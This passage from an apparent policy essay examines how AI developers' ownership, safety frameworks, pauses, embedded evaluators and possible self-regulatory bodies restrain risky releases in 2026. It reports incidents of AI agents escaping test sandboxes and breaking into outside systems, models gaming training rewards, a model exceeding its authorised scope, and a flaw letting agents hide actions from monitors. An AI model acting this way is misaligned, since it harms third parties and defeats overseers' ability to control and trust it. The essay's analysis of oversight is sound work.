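| Who elects the directors? | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Does the overseer gain if the company grows? | Yes, through its 26% stake | No |
| Who first decides on a release? | Altman or a designated substitute | The prospectus does not make this clear |
| Who can overrule that decision? | The foundation's safety committee | The board, most of which the trust elects |

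OpenAI has a stronger written power to stop a release than Anthropic does, and an attorney general has grounds to object if OpenAI ignores that power. Anthropic's trustees have less financial reason to allow a bad release. A developer could combine these advantages by giving a trust like Anthropic's direct power to halt releases.

### Cautious owners in older industries

AI companies have tested these structures for only a few years, but other industries have had unusual forms of ownership for decades. American savings institutions are a useful comparison because some belong to shareholders and others, called mutuals, belong to their depositors.

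Shareholders can gain from a bad gamble if someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose an institution has assets of 100 and owes depositors 95. If it holds safe loans, its shareholders keep 5. If it switches to risky loans that are equally likely to be worth 115 or 75, the average value of its assets falls to 95. But shareholders receive 20 if the loans do well and nothing if they do badly, for an average of 10, twice what they keep with safe loans. The depositors, or whoever insures them, lose an average of 10. A mutual has no separate shareholders to collect the 20, and its managers gain little personally from a successful gamble.

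Esty (1997), in *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, compared mutual and shareholder-owned savings institutions during the 1980s, when many American savings institutions failed. Profits varied more at the shareholder-owned institutions, and institutions with more variable profits tended to hold riskier assets. Institutions that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership also moved into riskier assets afterwards. The conversions are more persuasive evidence because they allow each institution to be compared with its own past. However, they do not prove that the change in ownership caused the added risk, since managers who already planned to take more risk had a reason to convert.

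In Denmark, foundations control several large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, usually through shares with extra votes. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed companies with foundation owners performed no worse than others, so caution did not visibly cost their investors money.

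Selection may explain part of the difference. Founders who leave a company to a foundation usually leave a successful one, which would probably have survived longer than average under any owner. The Danish state also supervises these foundations, so private ownership rules alone do not account for their record.

Mutuals and foundations have good reason to limit financial risk, because a failure would destroy the institution they own. But much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people with no connection to the developer. An owner that wants its company to last a century will avoid heavy debt, but might still rush a model to market if falling behind threatened the company more than an accident would. Esty's and Thomsen's results therefore support the claim that ownership affects caution, but they provide much less evidence about whether it makes companies careful to avoid harming strangers.

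### When the company needs more capital

Investment banking partners had a more direct reason for care, since they stood to lose their own money. The New York Stock Exchange barred publicly owned firms from membership until 1970. The large investment banks then went public in waves, ending with Goldman Sachs in 1999. *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) explains the change with a model and historical data. New technology made the partners' personal skills less important relative to capital, and a partnership could raise only so much capital from its partners.

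This history shows that a cautious form of ownership can disappear when an industry needs more money than cautious owners can supply. It does not prove that going public made the banks reckless. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had given up partnership long before they collapsed in 2008, but so had Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which survived.

AI developers need far more capital. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most of any public offering on record, and suppliers and cloud companies invested another $26 billion privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's structure did not put investors off. The shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and rose by more than 34% on their first day, even though Anthropic had warned buyers that its mission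 could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's duty to balance profit against its mission might lead some investors to discount the stock. The price does not show whether investors valued Anthropic's caution or expected it to cost them little.

The founders' votes and the trust protect Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company must still pay its bills. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share of the listing's proceeds and the private investment add about $105 billion, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion. This is more than three times the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, so its directors can afford to delay a model for some months. But it is only about a quarter of Anthropic's $895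 billion in total commitments. To pay the rest, the company needs years of revenue or more money from investors.

Investors can also attach conditions to their money without holding a majority of votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a long pause made Anthropic miss such a target, the company could lose funding just as its income fell. The trustees, who own no stake in the company, would still have to consider whether it could pay for its computing power.

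On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as necessary to be confident in its models' safety, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep as long as the founders agree with it, but those votes also prevent public shareholders from enforcing it by vote if the founders change their minds.

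In September, OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* reports that by November its president, Greg Brockman, thought a listing in 2027 likely, and the company had stepped up its private fundraising. OpenAI can keep training and selling models while it waits, so postponing a listing is not restraint in itself. Private investors can also demand changes in return for money, as shareholders can, and a company that needs new funding every few months has to listen to them. The foundation's right to appoint every director does not give it the funds to replace an investor who leaves.

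## What have AI companies held back by their own decision?

A charter can let directors hold back a model, but it does not define when a model is dangerous enough to hold back. Developers try to settle that in advance by publishing safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one, and specifies who decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the idea as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company must add stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic switched on such protections in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

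A company can fail to apply a safeguard it has adopted. Until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report that its framework requires it to publish.

### One threshold, from test to release

The highest level for hacking ability in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

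On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

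OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that involved writing attacks for known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on that benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

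OpenAI then had to judge Astra's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test checked whether models could be tempted to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The company judged these results, together with filters and live monitoring, good enough for release, but limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP, four weeks after the first warning.

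Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that these safeguards can interrupt users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. But OpenAI defined the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results itself. It did not specify a refusal rate below which it would have withheld Astra. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one attempt in twelve still gets past the model's own refusals and reaches the filters behind them.

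### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for a model that could help a team of experts make a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should have to make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it, but Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers.

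Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own measures match theirs.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the problem in the launch game. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory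 trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

These reasons support different conclusions. Uncertain tests are a reason to set the threshold lower or to act when in doubt, as OpenAI later did with Astra. The competitive argument is stronger, but it needs an extra assumption. In the launch game, even a lone delay halves the expected harm. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the careful developer's presence at the frontier does more good than its pause would. Anthropic believes this of itself. Mowshowitz doubts it, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to set a good example also induces others to race, which is not worth it if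 the example is inadequate.

The new rule also calls for a delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead and can wait without losing many customers. Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, which needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

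In Anthropic's defence, the old promise was weaker than it looked, because the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments. It could also have kept the wording but defined the higher levels so loosely that it never had to pause, and outsiders would have found that harder to notice. But frequent revision makes any commitment hard to rely on, and the change log in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July.

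### What the companies held back in 2026

Developers held back a good deal in 2026, even without a firm pledge. Two of the cases are less well sourced than the others. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) relies on the word of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) repeats the Wall Street Journal's account of GPT-6.1 Astra.

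| Act, 2026 | Trigger | How long | Disclosed cost | On sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | The model's hacking ability | Months | No figure | Other Claude models, later Fable 5 with safeguards |
| April: Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Models learning to cheat, and faulty environments | About a month | No figure | Existing Claude models |
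| July–August: Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models broke into real systems | Several weeks, longer for some environments | No figure | Existing Claude models |
| July–August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" | Existing GPT models |
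| By mid-September: Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not disclosed | No figure | Earlier Muse models |
| 20 September: OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | No figure | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date | The planned October release | GPT-6 Astra |

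The companies made all these decisions themselves. When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses, neither mentioned intervention by a board, a trust or an outside body.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Models at this stage can run code and use tools, so they can affect the outside world if their training environment is poorly isolated. Customers notice such a pause only when the next model arrives late.

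The restriction on Mythos Preview affected sales more directly, but Anthropic loosened it in steps. It extended Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It later sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and supplied Mythos 5 without those safeguards to selected partners. Restricting access by customer let Anthropic earn money from a technology that it considered too dangerous to sell openly.

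Companies also hold back models for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic revealed an internal system called Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it. A developer may shelve a model because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready, so withholding Model 2 counts as restraint only if Anthropic did it for safety.

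### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI's pauses came after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped the sealed environment of a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors far more of these runs, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

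Anthropic's summer pauses also followed failures. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards, had broken into real computer systems during tests. An outside testing company had mistakenly left the internet connection open. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped bring Anthropic's incidents to light, which is a practical argument for compulsory reporting. Anthropic later conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

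Anthropic had shown some restraint before these failures came to light. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, which it repaired before reusing them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

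An experiment makes it plausible that the freeze prevented worse accidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's ordinary models behaved as badly. However, Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself. The freeze also missed tests run by outside companies, where the April incident happened.

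The September pause was also useful because OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were sufficient. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

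Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run is the best example from 2026 of a developer slowing its training as a precaution. No particular incident prompted the delay, which came two months after the company's chief executive publicly called for slower progress.

### Small costs beside fast-growing sales

None of the training pauses interrupted sales. In the third quarter of 2026, when most of them took place, OpenAI earned roughly $109 million a day in revenue and Anthropic earned $185 million. Both figures are less reliable than audited annual accounts, because OpenAI is a private company and Anthropic's number comes from interim prospectus figures, which auditors do not usually audit in full.

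By a rough calculation, a short training pause may cost OpenAI little. Suppose its next model would raise revenue by 10%, and an 11-day pause delays that model by 11 days. With revenue of $109 million a day, OpenAI would postpone about $120 million in sales, just over 1% of a quarter's revenue. Idle chips and researchers would add to the cost, and the loss would be much larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. OpenAI has not published its own estimate.

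Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic held things back, but without figures they can't confirm that it gave up much by doing so. Both companies have shown they will stop training for days or weeks, but neither has accepted a delay long enough to threaten its market position.

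### The case for slowing down together

Anthropic and OpenAI staff have argued that longer delays need agreement among developers. In the summer, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that called for greater coordination. Anthropic then endorsed an industry-wide mechanism for slowing down as soon as possible, provided it was lawful, effective and verifiable.

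In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, which The Indian Express sets out in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could speed up progress until safety work can no longer keep up. Second, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage if they were more capable. He warned that within six to twelve months, such agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

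Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access an employee has. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states, while restricting China's access to advanced chips to keep it from overtaking them during a slowdown. Anthropic committed only to the first step. It could not take the second alone, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

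Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also endorsed the essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them from the public would still leave the danger from internal use, and the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own tests.

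Some people suspected that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share listing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions this suspicion but takes Amodei's worries at face value. Whatever the motive behind it, the proposal would suit an established leader, because a common limit on progress also restrains companies trying to catch up.

In mid-September, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's delay of its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat. His example partly supports this view, since several developers did delay work without any agreement. But leaving a company to decide alone is safe only if it notices the danger in time and is able to wait. Anthropic did not notice its first break-in for three months, and Meta had disclosed in August that one of its unfinished models hacked an outside system during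 a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have made the most progress on the first of Amodei's steps. Outside testers used to examine a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo, an evaluator, stands to gain work from this argument, but the July incidents support it.

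Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to admit METR, an outside evaluator, by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Under this arrangement, METR has already produced heavily redacted findings on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

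OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

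Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has kept part of Altman's promise. Neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. The evaluators' influence comes from what they can publish, and the developers choose the evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication before the terms were settled.

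Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

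## When does an industry police itself effectively?

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic work on terms that each company negotiated for itself. Competing firms can instead set up a self-regulatory body, an organisation that writes and enforces rules for all its members. Such a body could solve the launch game if it caught developers that broke the rule and made them lose more than the 6 they gain. American nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have all tried to police themselves, with very different results.

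### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies running America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to inspect each plant. The utilities help draft the standards, but INPO sets them. It grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 4 and explains its findings directly to the utility's chief executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to these meetings, pressure from other utilities, and the effect of grades on insurance rates.

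The utilities have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, all the reactor owners must contribute. Jack Devanney, a critic of federal nuclear regulation, argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers. He adds that although INPO membership is voluntary in theory, a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

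The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, keeps its grades secret, which makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes. But by 2000 it had twice shown an assessment to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a plant to shut down and did so in one of those cases.

Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News that inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited them for the industry's high standards. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of INPO, Rees also judged self-regulation a surprising success.

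It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how the NRC reviewed its own basic safety policy after Three Mile Island, so both kinds of oversight changed at about the same time. INPO keeps its grades secret, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with bad grades improved faster. Both INPO and the NRC also missed a large corrosion hole in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until a worker found it in 2002.

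### Chemical manufacturers grade themselves

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, such as working continually to reduce waste, but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

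In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Federal law already required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

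Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and they improved more slowly than non-members after joining. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record. However, that test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm.

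Emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half over the decade. They fell faster after 1990 because of firms outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards those firms. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A careless firm could join for the reputation and then do little, and membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careless firms from careful ones. The association could also protect its members more cheaply by trying to sway public opinion directly than by cutting pollution.

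The association later became stricter. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped bring about reform. Their data end in 1996, so their finding does not apply to the programme with outside checks. Such checks should stop firms from inflating their own grades, but they would do less to cut pollution if each firm still chose its own targets, because an auditor would check only whether the firm had followed its own plan.

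### Stockbrokers under a public agency

American stockbroking firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, membership is compulsory and the industry funds FINRA. The SEC must approve new rules and can change or delete existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

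The SEC has used its power over FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In the early 1990s, the association failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association, which agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. The SEC had begun to investigate after two economists noticed a suspicious pattern in the dealers' published prices.

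FINRA's arrangement has lasted, and a public agency has corrected it, but this does not prove that it keeps misconduct low. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on financial history to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

### Which conditions matter?

The three cases suggest five conditions that might make self-regulation work. The table also applies them to frontier AI as of late 2026.

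| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care to 1996 | FINRA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes, a few dozen utilities | No, 130 to 160 firms | No, thousands of firms | Yes, about five leading developers |
| One member's accident hurts all | Yes, through shared insurance and public fear | Partly, through reputation | Weakly, through investors' trust | Partly, through reputation and the threat of new laws |
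| Inspectors understand the work | Yes | No inspectors | Yes | Partly, through evaluators such as METR |
| Real sanctions | Yes, through insurance and referral to the NRC | No | Yes, including fines and expulsion | No |
| A public authority can step in | Yes | Not to enforce the codes | Yes | Only case by case |

FINRA has operated with thousands of members and little shared loss, so an industry can police itself effectively without a small membership or substantial shared loss. INPO and FINRA both have expert inspectors, real sanctions and a public authority behind them, and Responsible Care had none of these. Three cases are too few to show which of these features matters most.

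The launch game helps explain why sanctions matter even when members share the losses. Suppose a disaster caused by developer B would also cost developer A 200, because the public would turn against the whole industry. At a 2% chance of disaster, A's expected loss from B's launch is 4. A would therefore pay up to 4 for an inspector who could stop B, but B still has the same reasons to launch. If the only punishment is expulsion and membership is worth 4 to B, B still gains a net 2 by breaking the rule, even if the inspector always catches it. INPO membership is worth far more than its reputational benefit alone because it is linked to insurance.

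INPO also had an advantage that the table leaves out. King and Lenox cite Rees's observation that government regulation reduced competition among utilities. A plant that closed for repairs lost money, but its customers rarely moved to another utility. If customers in the launch game could not switch developers, a delay would cost 3 whatever the rival did, while an untested launch would cost 4 in expected liability, so each developer would test its model even without a rule. INPO had an easier task than a body for AI developers would have, because AI customers can switch quickly.

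Stockbrokers compete for customers, as AI developers do, so FINRA is a closer match in this respect. But FINRA can wait until a firm cheats an investor and then order it to repay the money. That approach would not work for an AI catastrophe whose damage no developer could pay for.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to a standards authority

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and common standards. It publishes guidance and helps members share information about threats, but it does not inspect or punish its members.

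In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modelled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes a similar plan that the White House was reviewing and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. That plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

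Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to 李's summary, it would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the developers' voluntary commitments require and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself.

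Accredited auditors would give the authority stronger oversight than early Responsible Care had. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, though the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that each developer picks its own. But under the reported plan, the authority could not punish a developer that ignored an auditor, and no public agency could correct the authority if it grew lax.

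Thomas's design would fill both gaps by law. Any developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the body, and every model, including those for internal use, would have to pass safety tests. A federal supervisor, built from part of CAISI, could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. It could suspend a model or impose large fines for serious violations. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one developer.

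Congress could instead give these powers directly to an agency. Thomas replies that skilled AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private body. Both are good reasons to use a private body for inspections, but weaker reasons to trust it with the final decision, since the supervisor in Thomas's proposal would remain under the president's control.

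An AI version of INPO might need less new bureaucracy, but it would need a substitute for shared insurance. Congress could require all leading developers to help pay for a disaster caused by any of them, as it did for nuclear plants. Developers would then have a financial reason to demand inspections of their rivals. An INPO for AI would still need the backing of a regulator. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill, its co-chairman said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

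### Would joint restraint be legal?

A pact to develop AI more slowly could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such a pact.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone and object only to an agreement among rivals. But in the launch game, neither developer would slow down alone.

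Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

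Kanter's argument is stronger for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites official guidance from 2014 that lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers could probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw on the same basis, but the guidance does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or the pace of development. Antitrust law can also make it harder for an industry to enforce its own rules. King and Lenox cite it as one reason the chemical association had little power to punish its members.

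The Nasdaq case supports the sceptics, because dealers harmed customers while their own association was supposed to police them. A narrow antitrust exemption would carry less of this risk if a public agency had to approve each joint rule and could end it. Thomas suggests that, before Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

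### Secrecy and the largest firms

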